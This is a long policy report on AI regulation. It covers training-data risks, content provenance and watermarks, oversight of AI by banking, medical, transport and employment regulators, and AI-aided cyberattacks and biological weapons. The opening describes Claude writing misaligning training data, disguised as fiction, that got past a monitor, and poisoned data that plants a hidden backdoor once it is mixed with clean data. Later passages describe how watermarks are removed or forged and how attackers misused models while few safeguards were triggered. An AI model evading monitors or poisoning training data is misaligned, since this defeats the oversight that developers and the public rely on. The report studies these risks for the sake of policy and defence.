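Even a perfect record of ownership would not show what a model will learn. Some accurate, lawfully published science could help someone build a weapon, so an experiment described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* tried removing information on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from training data. Other data can distort a model's behaviour, as insecure code did to the model that recommended hiring a hitman. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with several other kinds of training.

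Developers screen their data for such material, but harmful data do not always look harmful. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test in which Claude had to write training examples that would get past a monitor much like Anthropic's own and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after many tries, usually by disguising the bad behaviour as fiction or role-play. The result shows that passing a screen is a weak guarantee against a capable attacker. It does not show how often dangerous data get through, because Anthropic deliberately made the test one-sided by letting Claude practise against the monitor, and screening is only one of its defences. A record of origin would have added little, because it could have listed the source of every example correctly without revealing that the data were harmful.

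A month later, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reported in *Homeopathic Learning* a way that poisoned data could escape even careful checks. Some poisoned examples had little or no effect when a model trained on them alone, but created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, when the researchers added harmless data of a similar kind. In one harmless demonstration, the poisoned data alone never made a model answer in German. With twenty times as much clean data added, the model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts containing the cue and to none of the others. In a more worrying experiment, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7 to 15.7 percent when the cue was present but stayed around 4 percent under ordinary instructions, so an evaluator who did not know the cue would probably not have noticed the change.

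Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small open-weight models that they trained further on data they made themselves, so nobody yet knows whether the effect occurs when a company trains a frontier model from scratch. If it does, it would undermine any rule that certifies datasets one at a time, because a supplier could honestly test a batch and find it harmless, and the developer could then make it harmful by mixing it with other harmless data.

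Regulators would therefore need to require tests on the finished model, including under conditions that resemble its training. They could also ask for checks on the whole data mixture before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) explores one such check, in which an AI judge estimates whether a dataset will make a model misaligned and flags the examples most likely to contribute. But a judge that looks at examples one by one could miss the kind of interaction that Clarke and colleagues found.

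Records of origin are still useful after a failure. If a supplier's data turn out to be poisoned, a developer with good records can find every model it trained on them, as a food company traces a contaminated ingredient. Records would also help an injured user who argued that flawed training data made the product defective. But a court deciding whether the developer was careful needs some idea of what careful testing involves, and researchers have not established that. The main thing missing here is a technical standard for testing, which neither copyright law nor a longer disclosure form can provide.

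### How signed metadata works and fails

People who see a video online cannot usually inspect the model or its data. They have to rely on the file itself. The best-known system for attaching a history to a file comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It works roughly as follows:

1. A camera or image generator writes a short record of how it made the file.
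2. It runs the image through a mathematical function that produces a short code, called a hash. Changing a single pixel changes the code. The record includes this code.
3. The device or company signs the record with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to, say, a camera maker.
4. A viewer's software calculates the hash again and checks the signature. If someone has altered the image without recording it, the codes do not match.
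5. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed record, so that a viewer can follow the changes.

A signature is practically impossible to forge without the key, but it is easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's record, and many websites discard the record when a user uploads a picture. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA data to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and the notice was hard to find.

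A valid signature can also mislead. It shows which device or company signed a file, but a camera will sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. Devices can also have faults. In 2025, a photographer found that one Nikon camera could be made to sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon had to revoke its certificates.

### How watermarks work and fail

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the metadata are gone. The generator watermarks an image by changing many pixels so slightly that people cannot see the difference, though software can detect it.

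Text has no pixels, so the generator has to alter its choice of words. A common method from 2023 works on tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Before each token, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. The model then slightly favours green. A reader sees normal prose, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the detector calculates

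*z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)*.

About half the tokens in unmarked text should be green, which gives a *z* near zero. If 140 tokens out of 200 are green, *z* is about 5.7, and the chance of unmarked text having at least that many is less than one in 100 million. If 14 out of 20 are green, the proportion is the same, but unmarked text would have at least that many about 6 percent of the time. A watermark can therefore identify a long essay with confidence, but not a short post. It is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a list of capital cities.

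Unlike signatures, watermarks survive ordinary copying, but someone who wants to remove one often can. Rewriting a text with another model replaces most of the marked words, and regenerating an image can erase the pattern in its pixels. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually switch the watermark off. Researchers have also found ways to imitate some watermarks, which would let an attacker make a real document look AI-generated. Not everyone can check for a watermark, because a company that published its secret key would make removal and forgery much easier.

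### What labelling rules require

The European Union and California now require some of these techniques by law. EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the same day California's AI Transparency Act took effect.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Required in AI-generated or altered text, images, audio and video | Required in images, audio and video |
| Visible label | Required for deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | Company must offer users the option |
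| Companies covered | Providers and users of AI systems, with exceptions | Generative AI providers with over a million monthly users |
| Online platforms | No general duty under these rules to keep others' marks | From 2027, large platforms must show provenance data and not remove them |

The EU also requires that chatbot users be told they are dealing with AI. According to EUbusiness, more than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to mark and label content. Enforcement is split between the AI Office and national authorities, and depends on governments giving the national ones enough staff. California requires companies to offer a free tool for checking whether their own system made a file, and can fine them $5,000 a day for each violation.

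Marks are most reliable on content from large companies that want to comply, and least reliable on content from people who want to deceive. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 videos on a website are AI-generated. If 90 percent of these come from services that mark their output, and the mark survives in 80 percent of those, a detector would identify 4,320. That would be a great improvement, but 1,680 of the remaining 5,680 videos would be AI-generated too, so a viewer who trusted every unmarked video would be wrong about 30 percent of the time.

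California's duty on platforms addresses one of the worst failures, since signed records are of little use if websites delete them. The EU would do well to copy it. Rules on large companies won't make fraudsters label their fakes, but prosecutors can use existing fraud law to charge someone who imitates an executive's voice to steal money, even without a watermark.

Labels also do nothing about harms that don't depend on deception. A fake sexual image humiliates its victim even if everyone knows it is fake. Governments have turned to bans and removal requirements for these images. The European Commission's overview of the *AI Act* lists a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that generate such images without consent, and American law now requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

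Of the three problems, identifying AI-made content most clearly needs new technical standards, with a legal duty on companies to use them. These standards may eventually be more useful for proving that content is real than for catching fakes, because a news agency or police force has good reason to sign its footage and keep the signature intact, while a forger has good reason to remove a mark that identifies content as AI-made.

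## How much can regulators of finance, medicine, transport and employment absorb?

Banks, hospitals, carmakers and large employers used statistical software long before chatbots existed, so the agencies that oversee them have had time to learn how to check it. Their methods work well on AI that does one job. General-purpose models and agents are harder to check, partly because the agencies lack some of the powers, guidance and staff they need.

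### Banks' lending models

A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan can lose a lot of money if the model is wrong. Since 2011, American regulators have therefore expected banks to manage "model risk", the risk of harm from a faulty or misused model. Staff who did not build the model check whether its design is sound, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it while the bank uses it.

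A bank can test a model that predicts loan defaults in the same way whether it is a simple equation or a neural network, by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. Suppose the model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 borrowers will default. The bank should expect about 200 defaults, and if borrowers default independently of each other, chance will rarely move the total by more than about 30. A total of 320 would mean that either the model is wrong or the economy has changed, and the bank would have to find out which.

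Lending law can also apply to a particular model. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested the model for such disparities.

Federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new guidance keeps the basic checks but excludes generative and agentic AI as too "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The bulletin also states that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

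In November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. Examiners are to judge a system more by the damage it could do than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money may therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible and required no new statute. But as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, the framework sets no expectations for banks, so an examiner who finds a badly controlled agent still has to rely on banks' general duty to operate safely.

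PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners were at least asking banks about AI as a routine part of examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and that their umbrella group gave them a set of questions and risk tiers in September.

### Medical devices that change after approval

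The FDA reviews most AI medical devices before they go on sale. Its public list, which is incomplete, had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways*. An earlier analysis, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, counted 1,247. Of those, the agency authorised 253 in 2024, or about one every working day.

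About 96 percent of the listed devices took the "510(k)" route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route usually requires no clinical trial. Only 21 devices went through the strictest process, premarket approval. The totals show that the FDA can handle many AI products, but they are weak evidence that those products help patients.

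FDA review works best when a device has a narrow purpose. In April 2024, the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines 22 measurements to place a hospital patient in one of four risk groups. The company could test it by checking which patients later developed sepsis. Epic's flawed sepsis tool had reached hospitals without FDA review.

Updates are harder to handle. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so significant changes generally require a new submission. To address this, the agency proposed "predetermined change control plans" in 2019, in which the manufacturer describes in advance what it intends to change and how it will test the result. For example, a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays might get permission to retrain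 it on images from new scanners, provided that each version still finds at least 90 percent of the tumours in a fixed test set.

Most manufacturers of AI devices are not using these plans, according to a study covering 2023 to 2025 described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, so use may grow. But a plan can only cover changes the manufacturer foresees, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot whose next version may have unforeseen abilities. The FDA also does not yet identify which devices contain language models, though its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* encourages companies to disclose this so that a future version of the list can identify them.

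### Crash reports and recalls

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts once a car is on the road. Since 2021, it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It can also order a recall, which for software may mean only sending the cars an update.

In 2025, Waymo robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix their software. Before the recall, Waymo had said it had updated the cars, but Austin's school district then reported more violations. Officials could check the company's assurances because the school buses carried cameras.

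Crash reporting also depends on companies being honest. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had hit her. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. California could impose a stronger sanction because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The state suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

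Britain wants more proof before self-driving cars reach the road. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The standard is clear, but showing that a car meets it takes a lot of driving. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same statistical rule that applies to Utah's prescription trial, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. Regulators cannot wait that long for every new version of the software, so they also need data on minor crashes and near misses.

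### Hiring software and old discrimination law

American employment law prohibits some practices that have a "disparate impact", meaning they look neutral but exclude far more people from one group than another, even if nobody intended it. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate for one race or sex that is below 80 percent of another's suggests such an impact. If software passes 200 of 1,000 male applicants to a recruiter but only 120 of 1,000 women, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, and the employer may have to show that the software measures something the job requires.

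*Mobley v. Workday* is testing how far this law extends to AI. Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday sells software and does not employ the recruiters, but the court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, notes that the judge wanted to avoid loopholes in liability and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, supported the theory.

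Mobley has won several more rulings. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin held that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets job applicants, as well as employees, sue over disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). She later allowed claims under California law too, because Workday has its headquarters in California (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

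More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group, arguing that most members have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Workday also argued that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The second argument is weak by itself, since most job applications fail anyway and the claim depends on whether older applicants fail more often. But the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

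In Mobley's case, Judge Lin has so far adapted existing law to a new kind of defendant without help from Congress. But the plaintiffs lack the information to calculate a selection rate. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since 2023, but they cover sex, race and ethnicity rather than age. A requirement to record who was scored, including their ages, would help people like Mobley more than another law against discrimination.

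### What makes these systems manageable

All four kinds of software have a defined use and a measurable outcome. In most cases, a licensed or registered firm is responsible, and an agency can inspect it.

| System | Outcome to measure | Responsible firm | Who can investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending model | Defaults, compared with predictions | Bank | Bank examiners |
| Sepsis tool | Cases found and missed | Device manufacturer | FDA |
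| Robotaxi | Crashes and traffic violations | Operator | NHTSA and state agencies |
| Hiring software | Selection rates by group | Employer, and perhaps the vendor | EEOC, usually after a complaint |

Employment fits this pattern least well. Employers do not need a licence to hire people, and the EEOC does not routinely inspect them as examiners inspect banks. Enforcement therefore depends more on private lawsuits such as Mobley's.

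### Where the pattern breaks

General-purpose models have no single use, which makes them hard to test and also puts them beyond some regulators' powers. The FDA's authority over software depends largely on what its maker intends it for, so a company that sells a general assistant can usually stay outside device rules even if many users ask it about their symptoms.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and five student researchers studied how British regulators of online platforms, personal data and finance could deal with autonomous AI. Their paper, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, July 2026), describes a supply chain in which nobody has all the relevant information. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service agent from a software company that built it on a frontier model. The model's developer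 knows how the model tends to fail but not what the bank will use it for. The bank doesn't know about those failures, and trade secrecy discourages the other two companies from disclosing them, yet the financial regulator holds the bank responsible.

Contracts can help regulators oversee suppliers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already requires firms that outsource important work to make sure the supplier discloses serious problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives it access to data and premises. Cloud companies responded by offering special terms to financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect AI companies to resist making similar promises about agents, whose mistakes are hard to predict. American regulators are revising their own guidance on suppliers and asked for comments on a draft in September 2026 (Federal Reserve Board, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party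 risk management guidance*, 2026).

Agents also make it harder to supervise the firms that use them. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the steps, and its behaviour may drift as it works. Firms have a reason not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring creates evidence that they knew about a problem, and they can plead ignorance if they barely look. Regulators can weaken this incentive by being more lenient with firms that report their own failures, as Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says it may be.

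A single agent can also fall under several regulators. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) describes an example given by Britain's four main regulators for digital markets, a retail assistant. It might handle personal data (a matter for the ICO), arrange credit (the FCA), show customers other people's posts (the communications regulator, Ofcom) and push them towards a purchase (the Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA). Such overlap is a nuisance, but gaps in regulators' powers are a worse problem. When Ofcom investigated illegal AI-generated images on the social network X, it could examine whether X had protected users from seeing them, but it had no power to investigate how the separate Grok service created them.

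Some risks are invisible from inside any one firm. If many banks use agents built on the same model, the agents may all sell at once without any agreement between them. A parliamentary committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests for the British financial system by the end of 2026. These would extend an existing tool, as central banks already test how banks would cope with a crash.

### Powers without enough people or guidance

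An agency may have the legal power it needs but too few staff to use it. The FDA can refuse to authorise a device, but it needs reviewers to assess the application. In March 2025, the US health department announced plans to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said device reviewers would be spared. NHTSA lost about a quarter of its staff that year, as robotaxis were spreading to more cities. These figures cover whole agencies and do not show how many AI specialists remain.

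In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes argue that agencies should hire AI engineers to work alongside their lawyers. Both work for Norm Ai, a company that applies AI to regulation, but the advice is sound because a bank examiner who cannot test an AI agent has to accept the bank's description of it.

Policy can also weaken a regulator that has enough staff, including engineers. The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024. A year later, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases less priority, and the EEOC instructed its staff to close complaints that relied only on that theory. In October 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged bank regulators to scrap new policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks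 (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

### Britain's test of the sector approach

Britain has relied on existing regulators more deliberately than most countries. In 2023, the government published five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and asked regulators to apply them in their own fields. It still has no general AI statute or central AI regulator, as the law firm BTO explains in *The use of artificial intelligence agents and compliance with consumer law*.

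UK regulators' progress on AI has been uneven so far. Reed and colleagues found that the ICO's main AI guidance covered only systems from before generative AI. Guidance for autonomous AI was still at the research or consultation stage at Ofcom, the ICO and the FCA. Firms were therefore reluctant to invest in safeguards that their regulator might later reject. *The Future of Agentic AI* (DRCF, 2026), a joint paper by these three regulators and the Competition and Markets Authority, warns readers not to treat it as current or future policy.

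The CMA has moved faster than the regulators Reed and colleagues studied. In March 2026 it published practical guidance on agents, whose central message is that consumer law applies to them in the same way as to human staff, according to Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). A shop whose agent misleads a customer cannot blame the software. The CMA could say this quickly because the law already judged shops by how they treated customers, whether a person or software dealt with them.

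The EU's AI Office, a new institution, had also published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether relying on old institutions caused the delays elsewhere.

Reed and colleagues conclude that the basic tools of British regulation still suit autonomous AI, but that regulators also need to oversee suppliers and monitor systems while they run. They suggest judging an agent by whether it performs at least as well as a person would, until better measures exist. They also think regulators will need their own AI to monitor so much activity, and a 2026 review for the FCA recommended building it. They suggest that large AI providers might analyse system-wide risks themselves, because they have most of the expertise. Microsoft funded the research, and providers would have an interest in playing down risks from their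 own products. A regulator that relied on their analysis would need enough experts to challenge it.

Britain already has one way to oversee those providers. Since 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. A designated company must assess its own resilience every year, take part in tests and submit to review by financial regulators. In July, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026. Designation would let financial regulators get information directly from companies they now learn about mainly through banks, but it would not protect a hospital using the same model.

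## Do AI-aided cyberattacks and biological weapons call for limits on models or for stronger defences?

A hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic tool can complain to a regulator or sue the manufacturer, but a criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers has no licence to lose and will not file incident reports. Criminal law already forbids the break-in, but police have to identify the hacker, who may live in a country that will not extradite him. Policy therefore has to target something other than the attacker. A developer can withhold a dangerous model or train it to refuse. Police and suppliers can cut off other things the attacker needs, such as rented servers or laboratory materials. The hospital can repair its software and keep backups, so an attack fails or does less damage.

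Police already fight cybercrime, with limited success. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an international operation that took down 106 servers and domains belonging to one criminal network in June 2026. Bumblebee, an earlier target that criminals use to deliver malware, returned within five months. Most of the debate about AI misuse is therefore about limiting models and defending potential victims.

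### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, would put most of the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to prevent harm by restricting who can obtain a dangerous capability. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that nuclear nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Even so, enforcement has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

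AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps researchers' freedom to move abroad. Even then, a discovery that made training much cheaper could make these restrictions ineffective. Better defences, by contrast, work whether an attack comes from a human hacker, an American model or a Chinese one.

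Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the spread of computer worms, which did billions of dollars of damage in the early years of the internet. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically and distributing patches faster. Governments did not restrict computers in response. For years, some of the testing tools have been better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. The tools ended up helping defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems.

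The same essay admits that this transition was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. It also explains that governments neglect resilience because stronger defences require legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while an order to a handful of AI companies requires only a decision by the executive. This is a serious practical weakness in the proposal, which depends on governments funding those defences.

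### What is a delay worth?

People who favour restrictions can concede that they are temporary, because even a few months matter when defenders are slow. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using, according to a Moody's report covered in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). If they repaired half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 87 days, a six-month delay would cut the number of exposed systems by about three-quarters.

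The calculation assumes that defenders know what to repair. A delay helps much less if defenders do not get the model, or a list of the flaws it has found, before attackers do.

A delay is also worth more when the damage is permanent. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it cannot make patient records private again once criminals have published them, and nobody can recall a virus that is spreading from person to person.

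Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this argument. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly modest intervention that could give defenders time. They disagree with supporters of nonproliferation about how far to rely on such measures, and the answer depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Uren compares Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, with American models that were at most two months older. An independent evaluation found Kimi competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Restricting closed models may therefore delay the most difficult attacks by some months but have little effect on routine ones.

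### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to a few large technology companies first, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank policy paper, calls this "differential access" and urges governments to treat such models as a national security risk. The programme, Project Glasswing, later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

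Whether the restriction was justified depends on how much better the model was. A hacker has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, a working way to use it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen tests, most of which tested exploit development. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

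The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. In the code of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

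Epoch AI's estimate implies that models following the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview around November 2026. But by mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was already as good at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). A rival's success does not automatically end the head start, because OpenAI can also choose who uses its model. Still, AI's cyber abilities are improving so quickly that any forecast of the delay is unreliable. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the AI Security Institute cut its estimate of how long these abilities take to double from eight months to 4.7, and that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

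Attackers could already do a lot with older models. Uren describes a hacker of modest skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations. According to Uren, this is because a request from a criminal can look exactly like one from a professional testing a client's security. Safeguards that judge only the request can therefore miss attacks, which is a reason to check who is asking. Anthropic moved in this direction in October, when it merged its restricted programmes into three tiers of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

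Identity checks work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Uren therefore calls the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on security. He is probably right that these models can't be kept from criminals permanently. Glasswing aimed only to give defenders a head start, so its success depends on how they used that time.

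### More flaws than people can fix

So far defenders have used AI to find flaws much faster than they can fix them. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries that year in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Another count found 48,150 for all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the new entries to AI, and that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

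Attacks still increase if attackers exploit a steady share of a growing number of flaws. If that share was 1.4 percent in both years, they exploited about 670 of the flaws from 2025 and 1,400 of those from 2026. Google used a narrower measure and found a smaller rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that hackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the yearly rate.

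Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mostly to study flaws that others have already published, rather than to discover new ones. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Hackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups had joined them by the end of the week.

Something similar happened in November to OpenEMR, medical records software that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it and set up vulnerable copies as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attacks began within a day. A clinic that took the typical 87 days to install a patch would have been exposed for nearly all of that time. Finding and publishing flaws can therefore make users less safe if they cannot install patches quickly.

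AI does not yet seem to be behind most attacks. Townsend's *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (2026) reports that AI appeared in 8 percent of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. That figure could be too low, since a hacker who used AI to write a program may leave no sign of it. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic.

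VulnCheck's main criticism is that few of the software flaws Anthropic finds get fixed. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

The figure of 217 makes the programme look worse than it is. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out, Anthropic's own total of patched flaws is 629, because the ledger's "fixed" label does not cover every repair. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and repaired in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, so it is not a neutral critic. Even on Anthropic's figures, however, the backlog is growing:

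| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance and the November ones from Anthropic (2026). Between those dates, Anthropic reported more than six flaws for every one that maintainers patched.

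Much of the delay comes from checking whether possible flaws are real. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic now also sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, which leaves the checking to maintainers, many of them volunteers. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six minor flaws and still had nine to assess.

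AI could eventually write the repairs as well, but in mid-2026 it could not do so reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models to patch six serious and complex flaws under many conditions. The models seldom produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program unchanged. They often blocked one route of attack but left another open. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but maintainers would still have to check the results. Paying for more maintainers, and for more technicians to install patches in hospitals and schools, would probably achieve more at present than finding another 10,000 flaws.

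### Making manufacturers responsible for repairs

Product-security law can bind the company whose software a hacker exploits, though it cannot stop the hacker. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most connected devices and software on the EU market, except products with their own rules, such as medical devices and cars. Although the Act is recent, it is not an AI law, and it applies whether or not the attacker used AI to find the flaw.

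Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. From December 2027, manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws and must supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

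These duties address one cause of slow patching, which is that a manufacturer earns nothing from repairing a product it has already sold. They do less about the other causes. The Act exempts open-source software developed outside a business, which is fair to volunteers but leaves the maintainers on Anthropic's list with the same backlog. Customers may also never install the patches that manufacturers supply. Another EU law requires hospitals, energy companies and other essential services to manage their cyber risks, but it cannot provide the technicians to do the work. American federal law imposes no equally general duty on manufacturers.

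For cyberattacks, the evidence mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Patches, backups and duties on manufacturers help against every attacker, and existing law can require much of this. The evidence also supports restricting the release of a model that is well ahead of the others, provided that defenders get it first and have enough people to fix the vulnerabilities they find. The case for banning open-weight models because of routine hacking is much weaker, since criminals can already do a lot with the models they have downloaded.

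### Biological weapons do have a bottleneck

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. AI may make information easier to find, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. They favour screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls.

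They call these measures resilience, but screening DNA orders is also a form of nonproliferation, because it restricts who can obtain something dangerous. It restricts a physical material instead of a model. They doubt that nonproliferation can work for AI mainly because AI has no equivalent of uranium. By the same reasoning, nonproliferation should work better for biological materials.

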